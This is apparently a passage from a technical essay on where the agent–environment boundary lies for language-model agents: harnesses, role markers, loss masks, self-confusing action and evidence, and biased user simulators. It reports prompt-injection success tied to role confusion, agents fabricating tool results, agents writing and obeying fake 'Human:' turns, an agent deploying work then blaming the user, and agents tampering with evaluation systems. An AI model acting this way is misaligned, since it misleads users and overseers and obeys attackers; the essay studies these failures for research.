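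A harness that drops text has the same effect. Suppose customers say at the start whether they want a window or an aisle seat, and half want each. The harness drops this message before the assistant picks a seat, and the assistant cannot ask again. If we count the dropping as part of the agent, the environment did supply the preference, and an optimal policy picks correctly every time. If we count it as part of the environment, no policy can do better than 50%. The actual assistant gets 50% under either description. As Jiang points out, the expected return of a fixed policy from the start of the task does not depend on the boundary, since one can estimate it by running the policy and averaging the results. Moving the boundary can change the values of individual states, the optimal policy and the optimal return.

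This matters for theory because many guarantees refer to Q\*. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and only one available action, which earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner can consider only one function, which always predicts 0.5. If the environment merges the two situations into one state, the prediction is exactly right on average, and a standard theorem guarantees a return of 0.5. If they are separate states, the prediction has a mean squared error of 0.25, and the same theorem guarantees only

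0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5

which says nothing, because rewards here are never negative. The learner, the data and the true return of 0.5 are the same in both cases.

Jiang's remedy is to restrict what an analysis may refer to. Its assumptions and its notion of the best return may use states and actions only through the outputs of the learner's candidate functions, averaged over data that policies would naturally generate. Jiang concedes that this rule is not perfectly rigorous, but uses it to analyse fitted Q-iteration, a method that learns values from logged data by repeated regression. Two conditions replace the usual ones:

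- **Coverage.** For any candidate functions f and f′, and any distribution ν of states and actions that the relevant policies could produce, ‖f − f′‖²_ν ≤ C · ‖f − f′‖²_μ. Here μ is the distribution of the logged data, C is a constant, and the norms are mean squared differences. Candidates that differ where a policy might go must also differ somewhere in the logs.
- **Closure.** For every candidate f there is another candidate g with E_ν[g] = E_ν[r + γ max f(s′, a′)] for every such ν, where the maximum is over next actions a′. Regression on the logged data must also be able to pick out g.

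In the two-situation example, the constant 0.5 satisfies the corresponding condition for rewards wherever one draws the line, because the average reward is 0.5.

These statements hold only on average. In the usual theory, the Bellman equation holds at every state, so the value of an action always equals its expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Jiang drops this requirement, and the resulting guarantee compares the learned policy with one derived from the candidate functions, not with the best possible policy. The proofs are harder, and checking the conditions for every candidate and every distribution would take a lot of work. However, researchers can estimate each average from data, whereas Jiang proves that they cannot in general tell from ordinary logs whether Q\* is among the candidates. Jiang does not recommend abandoning the usual analyses, which are easier to work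 with.

Jiang also shows that demonstrations from an expert who sees more than the learner can be useless, even if the expert is optimal. If the airline assistant could ask about the seat again, it should do so whenever its harness has dropped the customer's preference. An expert with the full transcript would have no reason to ask, so its demonstrations would contain no examples of asking.

Jiang's boundaries all give the same number of steps, but with a harness the number can depend on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose the harness returns an error message and the model writes a valid call on its second attempt. There are two turns at the generation interface but only one at the tool interface. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, the value at the first attempt is 0.72 at the generation interface and 0.8 at the tool interface.

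### Summaries as actions or as dynamics

Yuj's shortening rule is a fixed program, so at the generation interface it is part of the dynamics. At the other extreme, the model may manage its own context. In the MiniMax report, an action can include an explicit context operation, and Guo and colleagues describe a system that offers context maintenance as a tool. A summary the model writes on request is an action like any other, and training can reward it.

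Many cases fall in between, because a harness may call a language model to write the summary. If that is a separate model with fixed weights, the summary is still part of the dynamics. If it is the model in training, each update changes how the harness summarises, so the dynamics at the generation interface are no longer separable from the model.

Let q be the probability that the summary keeps the reservation code, and p the probability that the assistant then completes the task. Without the code it always fails. The expected return is J = q · p, and if both factors depend on the model's parameters θ,

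∇J = q∇p + p∇q.

A learner that treats the summary as environment text keeps only the first term. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, raising p by one percentage point adds 0.005 to the return, while raising q by one point adds 0.008, so the learner misses the larger gain. Treating the summary as an action restores the missing term. The same applies to sub-agents, which the MiniMax report counts as part of the environment. If a sub-agent runs on the weights being trained, the environment contains a copy of the policy.

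Shortening the input by a fixed rule can also make the dynamics look policy-dependent, as removing thoughts from the logs can. Suppose two assistants reach the same shortened input. In the part that the harness dropped, the first had cancelled the old booking in 90% of such runs, and the second in 10%. A lookup of that booking will now return "cancelled" 90% of the time for the first assistant and 10% for the second. The result has the same probabilities for both assistants given the full history, but not given only the current context window, which is the state in MiniMax's formulation. The predictions of a dynamics model that reads only the shortened input will therefore depend on which assistant produced its training data.

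Harnesses also differ in whether they keep the model's reasoning from earlier turns. In Hanna and Corrado's thought MDP, an environment action does not change the thought state, so a harness that deletes reasoning after each tool call violates that assumption. MiniMax found that keeping the reasoning gave consistently better results than deleting it, especially in deep search and software engineering.

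The model can also act on the harness. MiniMax asked its M2.7 model to improve an internal programming harness, and the model spent 100 rounds analysing failures, editing the code and testing the changes. Performance on the company's evaluations rose by 30%. By the report's definition, the model had rewritten part of its environment. In several incidents in 2026, agents also affected evaluation systems that designers had tried to keep out of their reach.

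### Changing only the harness

Lewis ran the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the same software-repair tasks with two configurations of Yuj. The control showed the model the whole conversation and stopped when the context window was full. The treatment shortened old results, told the model to change approach when it repeated itself, and corrected a few predictable command errors. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the model solved 43 of 169 tasks under the control and 72 under the treatment. On a second benchmark of 316 tasks, also with a small window, it solved 31 under the control and 72 under the treatment.

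With a window of 262,144 tokens, the difference on the first benchmark was close to zero. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from avoiding a full window, and a control that stops when its window fills is easy to beat. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the three changes.

Zhang and colleagues compared complete, existing harnesses. They ran each combination of model and harness four times on every task. The table shows average scores out of 100 for two of the models on 45 difficult software repairs (SWE-bench-45), 75 tasks that require tracking a long context (LOCA-Bench), and 400 service tasks with a simulated user (VitaBench).

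| Model | Harness | SWE-bench-45 | LOCA-Bench | VitaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Codex CLI | 36.1 | 50.7 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenCode | 32.2 | 31.0 | 45.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | Codex CLI | 30.6 | 87.0 | 45.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | OpenCode | 62.8 | 21.0 | 49.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | Pi CLI | 52.2 | 12.7 | 49.3 |

On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax M3 scores from 12.7 to 87.0 depending on which of the four harnesses it runs in. Codex CLI gives the model its highest score there but its lowest on software repair. The differences are much smaller on VitaBench, the benchmark closest to the airline assistant. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues disabled the harnesses' own tools for that test, so the agents could act only through the service's functions.

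Other comparisons found smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), the choice of harness changed the pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, although it changed token use by a factor of 40. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites one earlier analysis in which results varied more between models than between harnesses, and another in which weaker models were more sensitive to the harness. The largest effects above come from tasks that strain the context window, so they are probably larger than what a developer would see on short tasks.

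### Model or harness

These results make it hard to say how much of a score is due to the model. On SWE-bench-45, replacing DeepSeek V4 Flash with MiniMax M3 lowers the score by about 6 points with Codex CLI and raises it by about 31 with OpenCode. One can average over harnesses, but the average depends on which harnesses are included.

A standard way to describe this is to measure the interaction, the part of a result that the model's average and the harness's average don't explain:

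Δ = (score of the pair) − (model's average) − (harness's average) + (overall average)

Zhang and colleagues calculate this for how often runs finish properly. Applying it to the software-repair scores for these two models and two harnesses gives 62.8 − 46.7 − 47.5 + 40.4 = 9.0 points for MiniMax M3 with OpenCode. *MedicalHarness* separates variation in scores similarly and adds a component for differences between repeated runs.

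Individual failures can be just as hard to assign. Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi K2.7, another open model, on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that spans several simulated days. With Codex CLI, every run ended normally with a result that the benchmark could score, but the average score was only 12.0. With OpenCode, 88% of runs ended that way and the average was 70.4. In some runs, the model's reasoning included a plan to act, but the output contained neither a tool call nor any visible text. This happened in 40.5% of runs with Pi CLI, which also scored about 12, in 6.75% with Codex CLI, and in none with OpenCode. Within Pi CLI and within Codex CLI, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so most of the gap with OpenCode must have another cause.

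Chen and colleagues studied failures that require both a particular model response and a harness that handles it badly. They found 255 among 3,037 bug reports from four agent projects, or 8.4%. The pool contained only reports with substantial discussion or a linked fix, so 8.4% is not the share among all agent failures. The largest group was 108 silent errors, in which the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result. In one, Codex had edited several files when the harness automatically condensed the conversation and left out the edits. The agent then made a new plan as if it had just started, and waited for the user. This was reasonable given its input, but to the user it looked as if the agent had forgotten its own work.

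Users in these discussions often asked for safeguards in the harness, while developers sometimes attributed the problem to the model. Both can be right about the same bug. A better summary would have prevented this failure, and a model that checked the files before making a new plan might have prevented it too.

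## One network that can write both sides

A harness determines which text counts as the model's output, but a pretrained model has no such division. Pretraining fits one joint distribution over whole transcripts, so the network can predict both the customer's line 7 and the assistant's line 8 in the Denver conversation. The model is acting when software samples text from this distribution and sends it to a customer or a database, and predicting when the software only reads the text. The computation is the same in both cases. Developers later separate acting from predicting with role markers, stop tokens and the loss mask.

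### Markers, stops and masks

As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell recount in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), an early language model given "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?". Users learned to write "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, which made an answer the likely continuation. Developers later replaced these labels with special tokens that software inserts and users can't control. They added more markers for system instructions, tool output and reasoning as needed. A role marker is still only a token in the input, so it changes the probabilities of the text that follows but doesn't prevent the network from writing text for any role.

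A stop token ends a turn. During fine-tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, the model learns to write this token when its message is complete. The harness then stops sampling and waits for the customer or the tool. If the model left out the token after line 6, it would keep writing. A likely continuation of "Shall I move you to it?" is a customer saying yes, followed by the call that changes the booking. The text could be identical to lines 6 to 8, even though no customer had agreed.

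A harness can also stop the model at a chosen piece of ordinary text, called a stop sequence. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 agents in a harness without stop sequences. When an agent wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the call. Depending on the model, agents reported results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. The nine proprietary models produced 469 runs in which no tool ran, and in 462 of these the model had written a tool call and an answer together. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness but in 93.5% with its native function-calling format. These are older models, and the rates describe their behavior in this harness.

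The loss mask determines which tokens the model learns to produce. Training minimises

L = − Σⱼ mⱼ log p(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

where mⱼ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest. In pretraining, every token counts. When developers fine-tune on the Denver conversation, m is usually 1 for the assistant's lines and 0 for the customer's and the database's. Ye and colleagues argue that this lets the network's processing of user text specialise in comprehension, since it no longer has to predict the user's next word as well. But masking does not erase what pretraining taught. The network can still write line 7, and fine-tuning does not directly train it to write that line well or badly. Some developers change the mask so that agents also learn to predict tool outputs.

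Markers and masks separate the assistant's lines from everyone else's, but they don't record who wrote the assistant's lines. In fine-tuning data, the writer is often a person, who may have known things that aren't in the transcript.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, argue that a sequence model used as an agent can therefore mistake its own actions for evidence. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. The training data come from demonstrators who know which box holds the prize and always open it. The data show which box they opened (a) and what they found (x), but not the prize's location (z).

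Now the model plays. The demonstrators opened each box equally often, so it picks at random, and suppose it picks box 1. If it conditions on this pick as it would on a demonstrator's, Bayes' rule gives

P(z = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model then predicts a prize with certainty, as it would after picking box 2. In reality it will find a frog half the time.

The calculation uses the demonstrators' rule, under which a pick reveals the location, for a pick that the model made without knowing the location. The correct treatment is an intervention, written do(a), which sets an action from outside and cuts its link to its usual causes. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a lawn sprinkler. Seeing it on is evidence about the season, because people water more at some times of year. Turning it on yourself is not. For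 the boxes,

P(z = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(z = 1) = ½

and the probability of finding a prize is also ½. Once the box is open, its contents are ordinary evidence. An agent can learn from the effects of its actions, but not from having chosen them.

Separability also fails here. In a POMDP, the policy's terms cancel because the policy depends only on the transcript, but the demonstrators also saw z, so their terms do not cancel. P^π(prize | a = 1) is 1 when π is the demonstrators' policy and ½ when it is the model's, although the boxes work the same way for both.

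The error can also persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulate a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the model conditions on its own pull of arm 3, the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other arm, rise by a factor of 6. If the arm then fails to pay out, those odds fall by a factor of only 3. After one failed pull, the probability that arm 3 is best has risen from 20% to 33%. If the model instead treats the pull as an intervention, the probability falls to about 8%.

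Each version ran three times for twenty pulls. With conditioning, two runs settled on a wrong arm, and one of them pulled arm 3 nineteen times while collecting only five payouts. With interventions, all three runs ended up favouring the best arm. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation above explains the pattern.

In language, the hidden variable is whatever a writer knew but did not write down. Suppose airline clerks type "your fee has been waived" only after checking a screen that the transcript doesn't show. An assistant trained on their transcripts may produce that sentence by chance, and may then continue as if it had checked the screen, for example by confirming the refund amount.

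### The remedy and its limits

Ortega and colleagues propose two kinds of training signal. For the environment's text, the model learns from what happened, as in ordinary prediction. For actions, they propose a method they call counterfactual teaching. The model samples its own action and the interaction continues from there, while an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals what they would have done. The loss depends on the probability the model gave the expert's action. If the box game allowed a second pick, a model trained this way would often pick wrong the first time, and it would learn to rely on the box's contents.

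Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. If the demonstrator opened box 2 and the model picks box 1, the record doesn't show what happens next. A different record that starts with box 1 doesn't help, because it comes from a game in which the prize was in box 1. More data of the same kind would not fix this. Ordinary fine-tuning on human-written transcripts has the same limitation whenever the writers relied on hidden facts.

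A model must also keep track of which tokens were its own. For this purpose, a token the model chose and the same token from someone else are different symbols. Three binary tokens have 8 possible histories, but 64 if each token is also labeled as the model's own or someone else's.

Ortega and colleagues concede that the problem disappears when no unseen fact (a hidden confounder) influenced both the demonstrators' actions and what followed. If the data included the prize's location, conditioning and intervening would give the same prediction. The effect is also small when the observations reveal most of what the demonstrators knew. An airline assistant that reads the reservation before discussing it is less likely to make this error than one that answers from memory.

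### Training on the model's own runs

When a model generates its own training runs, it acts without the demonstrators' hidden knowledge, so its actions are no longer false evidence of that knowledge. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five change at random. The demonstrators know the whole code. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the ten fixed settings, but it also learns to predict that the lock will open once it has moved the other five switches.

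The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its own games, labelled with what really happened. The gap between its predictions and the true chance of success, measured as KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training mainly corrected its predictions. The demonstrations still helped, since a model trained only on random play solved 0.05% of games.

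Douglas and colleagues describe a related error, in which a model acts as if a less competent player will make its later moves. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. If a model learns from random players and imitates the winners, it opens with a diamond only a third of the time, because most players who opened with one later chose a heart and lost, even though the model itself would not. Retraining it on its own winning games raises the share to ½, then ⅔, then ⅘. The researchers prove that the process converges to an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action some probability.

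These results come from toy games, and Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to future work. Standard agent training may also give weaker results, because it usually masks the environment's text, whereas the padlock model learned to predict the outcome as well as its own moves. Reward can still discourage actions that rest on a false expectation, but only if the scoring detects the resulting mistakes. A rater who can't see whether a tool ran may prefer a confident invented answer to an honest report of failure.

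Tests of deployed models offer only indirect evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, has a section on input hallucinations. These include claiming to have tools that nobody provided and inventing the content of missing inputs, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that part of the card. On a separate test in the card, the model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Such errors can have many causes besides a model mistaking its own actions for evidence, so these results can't show how much training on a model's own runs helps.

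### Invented results and invented users

Invented results are also common when a tool runs but returns nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool and always gave it an unusable result. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either stated a value that the result could not support or blamed a restriction that did not exist. The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned:

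| Tool result | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Error message or timeout | 0.0% |
| "OK", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", but empty | 8.1% |
| "OK", but without the needed field | 14.0% |
| "OK", but out of date | 18.6% |
| "OK", but with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "OK", but with the value redacted | 45.3% |

Some of these answers only repeated the corrupted or redacted text as if it were the value, so not all are inventions. The pattern fits the argument about hidden knowledge, since people who answered after a successful lookup had normally seen a value. But the prompt's instruction to base the answer on the tool's value also contributed, and without it the rate was 10.2%. Adding a sentence that required the model to write, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded reduced the rate from 14.1% to 0.87%.

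Agents can also make calls that don't fit the environment. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents. The share was 46.6% among failed runs and 32.3% among successful ones. These calls are mistaken actions, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents invent observations.

The evidence for invented user turns consists of individual cases. Young reports on the forum LessWrong that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" between checks while monitoring training runs unattended, and then acted on it. Some of these messages changed how it monitored the runs. A harness that waits for a special stop token may not stop generation at a label written in ordinary text. Rare errors are also more likely to occur at least once in a long loop. If a model fails to stop properly in one turn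 out of 1,000, a run of 500 turns has a 39% chance of at least one failure.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects similar cases. In one, first described in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer asked the agent to list the worst typos in a draft article. The agent found them, wrote that they were intentional and that it should deploy the article, and then deployed it. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied that Dwyer had given the instruction to deploy.

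Dwyer first blamed the harness for labelling the model's internal messages as user text. Readers then reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, often near the limit of the context window, which made that explanation less certain. The raw transcript could help identify the cause. The harness is at fault if the transcript shows a user marker around the model's words, but if the words are in the assistant's turn and the model still attributes them to the user, the fault is in the model.

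Training can also change whose voice a model uses in its own turn. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that one preference-training method sometimes made a model answer as a character in the user's story. Another round of training, which favoured answers in an assistant's voice, substantially reduced this.

### Marker or style

An agent that treats tool text as an instruction makes the opposite mistake, giving part of the environment its user's authority. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by hiding commands in web pages or other material the agent reads. One possible cause is that the model identifies speakers by how they write instead of by their role markers.

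Ye and colleagues tested this by placing identical passages of web text inside five role markers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to tell which marker surrounded each passage. Since the passages were identical, the probe could only learn the effects of the markers. They then applied it to 200 real conversations in each of four open models. When they put the users' messages inside tool markers, the probe still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

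Reasoning showed the same pattern in a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The probe's average probability that the model's reasoning was reasoning was 85% with correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with user markers around the whole conversation. The probe's scores also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% where the command scored least like user text and 70% where it scored most like it.

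*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that markers do matter when style is held constant. The researchers put the same text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the network's internal representations. In 13 of 25 open models, the representation of the assistant version was distinct from the other two. Seven of these models could also say which messages were their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for text in the assistant role and at most 0.07 for text in the other roles. No model without this internal difference recognised its own messages. When the researchers edited the difference out of six models, all six stopped recognising their own messages.

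These findings are compatible. Both teams tested gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, and Li and colleagues found that both models could recognise their own messages after reasoning. Markers can therefore have a clear effect when nothing contradicts them, even if style outweighs them when the two conflict. Models may also distinguish mainly between their own text and everyone else's. In Qwen3.8-27B, changing the marker from user to system hardly affected the model's predictions. If tool markers work similarly, which Li and colleagues did not test, a model could recognise that it had not written a web page and still treat a command on the page as the user's.

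A model would also need an internal mark on its own text in order to treat its past actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues compare this mark to the copy of each movement command that the brain sends to its sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. Twelve of the 25 models showed no such mark. A model that has one must also use it to discount its own statements as evidence. Otherwise, it could recognise "The prize is in box 1" as its own guess and still expect to find the prize there.

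## When users' replies depend on the agent that was logged

A network that can write the customer's lines can also be used to test new assistants. Developers fine-tune it on recorded conversations with a loss mask that counts only the users' messages, then have it talk to an assistant that no real customer has used. This user simulator was trained on conversations with an older assistant, so its replies suit the new one only if users are separable, meaning that they answer the same transcript in the same way whichever assistant produced it, as Tennenholtz and colleagues assume.

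### What a transcript leaves out

The assumption can hold even though users have moods, plans and memories that no transcript records, since the environment in a POMDP also has hidden states and is still separable. For example, it still holds if a customer becomes impatient during a conversation, because the assistant can affect the customer's patience only through its messages, which are in the history. The assumption fails when the assistant influences customers in a way that the current transcript doesn't show.

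Customers' memory of earlier sessions is one such influence. Suppose customers accept the offer in line 6 half the time if their last booking went wrong and 90% of the time otherwise, and that lines 1 to 6 give no hint of which group a customer is in. If the old assistant mishandled the last booking of 20% of customers, 82% will say yes. Once a better assistant has reduced that share to 5%, 88% will say yes to the same six lines. The change is gradual because a customer's last booking changes only when they book again. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, model this kind of delay with an environment that depends on its own previous dynamics as well as on the deployed policy.

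Users also adapt to a system as they get to know it. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image by writing prompts, without telling them which image model they were using. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people with the older DALL-E 2. But running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of that improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model. Replaying recorded user messages to a new system can therefore miss much of its benefit. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) likewise points out that a recorded session with a coding agent does not show how the user would have replied to a different agent.

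The participants in the image experiment were reacting to images that a complete history would include, so the experiment does not show a failure of separability. Separability fails when people carry their new habits into the next session, which starts with an empty transcript.

An assistant can also change who uses it. Mandal and colleagues note that recommender systems do this. If a slow assistant drives away impatient customers, its logs will come mostly from patient ones.

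Usage data can make it hard to tell whether users have adapted or the mix of users has changed. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations, as judged by Claude, about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points within the same task, and 4 points after further controls for factors such as the model and the country. Experienced users may have learned to write better requests, but early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start, and people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data. If learning or dropout differs between assistants, replies to the same transcript could differ too. The data make this plausible but don't test it, because they don't compare assistants.

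Human clerks often act on facts that the transcript omits, so their logs raise the problem of hidden knowledge again. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes drug A mainly to wealthier patients, who tend to recover better on any drug. If the records omit wealth, drug A looks more effective than it is. The paper shows that observations before and after a decision can sometimes correct the error, but the method inverts matrices indexed by the possible observations, which is hardly feasible when an observation is free text. According to *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020), even small hidden influences can badly bias an evaluation if they affect every decision.

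### A label from the end of the conversation

Tennenholtz and colleagues' main finding concerns a different problem, which arises even if users are perfectly separable. Evaluators often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as an angry customer or one who has forgotten a passport number. A common method is to have a language model label each finished conversation, for example as "ended up frustrated". The simulator then learns to predict each user message from the label and the conversation so far. To test a new agent, the evaluator supplies a label and lets the conversation run.

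The label describes how the conversation ended, and the logged agent helped cause that ending. If customers became frustrated because the old assistant gave useless answers, the simulator learns to write angry messages whenever it sees the label, even to a new assistant that answers perfectly.

The researchers' simplest example is a shopping agent that recommends item 0 or item 1, after which the user buys or leaves. Item 1 sells 80% of the time and item 0 sells 20%. The logged agent recommended each item equally often, so half of the conversations ended in a purchase. Each conversation is labeled "purchase" or "no purchase". A simulated user with the label "purchase" always buys, and one with the label "no purchase" always leaves, whatever the agent recommends. The evaluator draws labels in the proportions found in the logs, half of each. A new agent that always recommends item 1 would therefore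 sell to 80% of real users but only 50% of simulated ones.

Theorem 1 gives the size of this error for any conversation. Write ℓ for the label and P^log for probabilities under the logged agent. With enough data, the simulator learns P^log(xₜ | hₜ₋₁, ℓ), which by Bayes' rule equals

P(xₜ | hₜ₋₁) · P^log(ℓ | hₜ₋₁, xₜ) / P^log(ℓ | hₜ₋₁)

The first factor is the user's real behaviour. The fraction measures how much the message xₜ raises or lowers the probability of the label. The probability of a whole simulated conversation τ with an agent π is the product of these terms and the agent's own probabilities over all turns, averaged over labels drawn from the logs. The real user terms and the agent's terms multiply to P^π(τ), the true probability of the conversation, so dividing by it leaves only the fractions and the label's starting probability.

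The fractions can then be regrouped. The denominator at each turn is the label's probability after the agent's previous action, so it can be paired with the numerator from just before that action. The starting probability cancels the first denominator. The result is

P_sim^π(τ) / P^π(τ) = E_ℓ [ ∏ₜ P^log(ℓ | hₜ₋₁, xₜ) / P^log(ℓ | hₜ₋₁, xₜ, aₜ) ]

where the average is over the labels that the annotator might give to τ. Each factor compares the label's probability just before the agent acts with its probability just after. If the action says nothing about the label, the factor is 1.

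In the shopping example, the probability of a purchase is 0.5 before the recommendation and 0.8 after the agent recommends item 1. The factor is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and 0.625 times the true rate of 80% gives the simulated rate of 50%. For users who leave after seeing item 1, the factor is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, so the simulated rate is 2.5 times the true rate.

The new agent's policy does not appear on the right-hand side. The error comes from the logged agent and is present even when the evaluator simulates that same agent. In that case, the overall purchase rate is correct, at 50%, but simulated users buy item 0 as readily as item 1.

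Few evaluators would measure sales with a simulated user whose description says whether they will buy, but labels that sound like personality traits are easier to misuse. Suppose a slow assistant makes 40% of its customers complain, and the annotator describes those customers as "impatient". A fast assistant might receive complaints from only 5% of the same population, but in simulation 40% of its customers will still be "impatient" ones who have learned to complain. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) also derives its user descriptions from whole conversations, and scores each description by how well a simulator given it reproduces the user's behaviour in the original conversation. This kind of test could favour descriptions that contain traces of what the original assistant did.

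### Errors that multiply

Theorem 2 concerns an evaluator who fixes the label and wants realistic conversations with that label and a new agent. At each turn, let ρₜ be the true probability of the user's message, given the label and the new agent, divided by its probability in the simulator. The product of these ratios, W, is the weight that would correct the user's side of a simulated conversation. W averages 1, so its variance measures how far the simulator's probabilities are from the true ones.

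If Vₜ is the variance of ρₜ at a given turn, that turn multiplies the expected value of W² by 1 + Vₜ. When Vₜ is at least η at every turn, it follows that after T turns

Var(W) ≥ (1 + η)ᵀ − 1

For η = 0.1, the lower bound on Var(W) is 0.61 after 5 turns and 5.7 after 20. By a common rule of thumb, the number of useful samples is the actual number divided by 1 + Var(W). At these bounds, 1,000 simulated conversations would give about 620 useful samples at 5 turns and about 150 at 20. Skipping the weights avoids this loss but leaves the estimate biased.

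A second example shows where the variance comes from. Users make requests A and B equally often. The logged agent succeeds with every A and half of the Bs, while a stricter new agent succeeds with half of the As and a tenth of the Bs. Conversations that began with A make up ⅔ of the successful ones in the logs and ⅚ with the new agent. The ratio ρ is therefore 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, and its variance is 0.125.

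A change of policy does not guarantee a positive η, although Tennenholtz and colleagues write that it does. If the new agent succeeded with half of the As and a quarter of the Bs, the share of A among successes would still be ⅔, and the variance at that turn would be zero. Geometric growth requires a mismatch at every turn.

To estimate the ratios, they trained two classifiers to predict the label from part of a conversation, one on logs from the old agents and one on logs from the new agents. The variance of W did grow rapidly, from 0.24 after two turns to 5.14 after five. A constant η of about 0.44 would produce the same variance after five turns. With simulators based on the open model Qwen3-32B, the variance reached 3.81.

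### Three remedies

An evaluator can avoid the bias by conditioning only on traits the user has before the conversation begins, such as a destination or a usual level of patience. The logged agent chose its actions from the transcript alone, so given the transcript, its actions carry no further information about these traits, and every factor in Theorem 1 equals 1.

The traits are hard to identify without reading the conversation. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) bases each user's description on earlier messages, kept separate from the session that the simulator must predict. Those messages may still reflect habits that the user formed with an older assistant. Tennenholtz and colleagues test a weaker version of this remedy. Their "cognitive profile" covers traits such as expertise and verbosity, but the annotator infers it from the complete conversation, so the agent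 may still have influenced it.

Another remedy replaces the single label with a user state that changes from turn to turn. The annotator reads only the conversation so far and describes the user's mood, mental load and intentions in a few words. The simulator learns to write this state first and then the message. Because the state never depends on later actions, it can't reveal how the conversation ends. An evaluator can no longer request a frustrated user, but can set a starting mood and a rule for how the state reacts, for example that the user loses patience when the assistant misunderstands repeatedly. Theorem 3 shows that the user's replies are then independent of the policy, by the same cancellation as in a POMDP.

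The remaining remedy keeps the label from the finished conversation but also gives the simulator the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions that define its role) during training. If the prompt is secret, the evaluator can write a summary of the agent's observed behaviour instead. The simulator can then learn that "ended up frustrated" implies different user messages with different agents.

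An evaluator can also simulate without labels and keep only the conversations that end as desired. This preserves the new agent's real influence on the outcome if the unlabelled simulator is accurate. Tennenholtz and colleagues found that this approach failed for detailed personas. The best of 512 attempts scored 0.34 for matching the persona, compared with 0.77 for a simulator trained on the labels. For a simple outcome such as frustration, which occurred in 8% to 13% of the real conversations in one of their tests, an evaluator would need only about ten attempts for each conversation kept.

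### Results on two datasets

The researchers used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to train simulators based on Gemini 2.5. The simulators then talked to a model trained to imitate the chatbots' side. In the table, "detailed requests" is the share of conversations in which the user wrote highly detailed prompts, and "gradual refinement" is the share in which the user refined a request over several turns.

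| User | Turns | Detailed requests | Gradual refinement | Task unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.31 | 11.5% | 48.4% | 85.4% |
| Simulator, no label | 3.55 | 11.3% | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| Simulator, label from the whole conversation | 7.37 | 24.5% | 28.7% | 83.2% |
| Simulator, cognitive profile | 5.19 | 14.1% | 29.1% | 83.8% |
| Simulator, turn-by-turn state | 4.78 | 21.1% | 30.2% | 76.8% |

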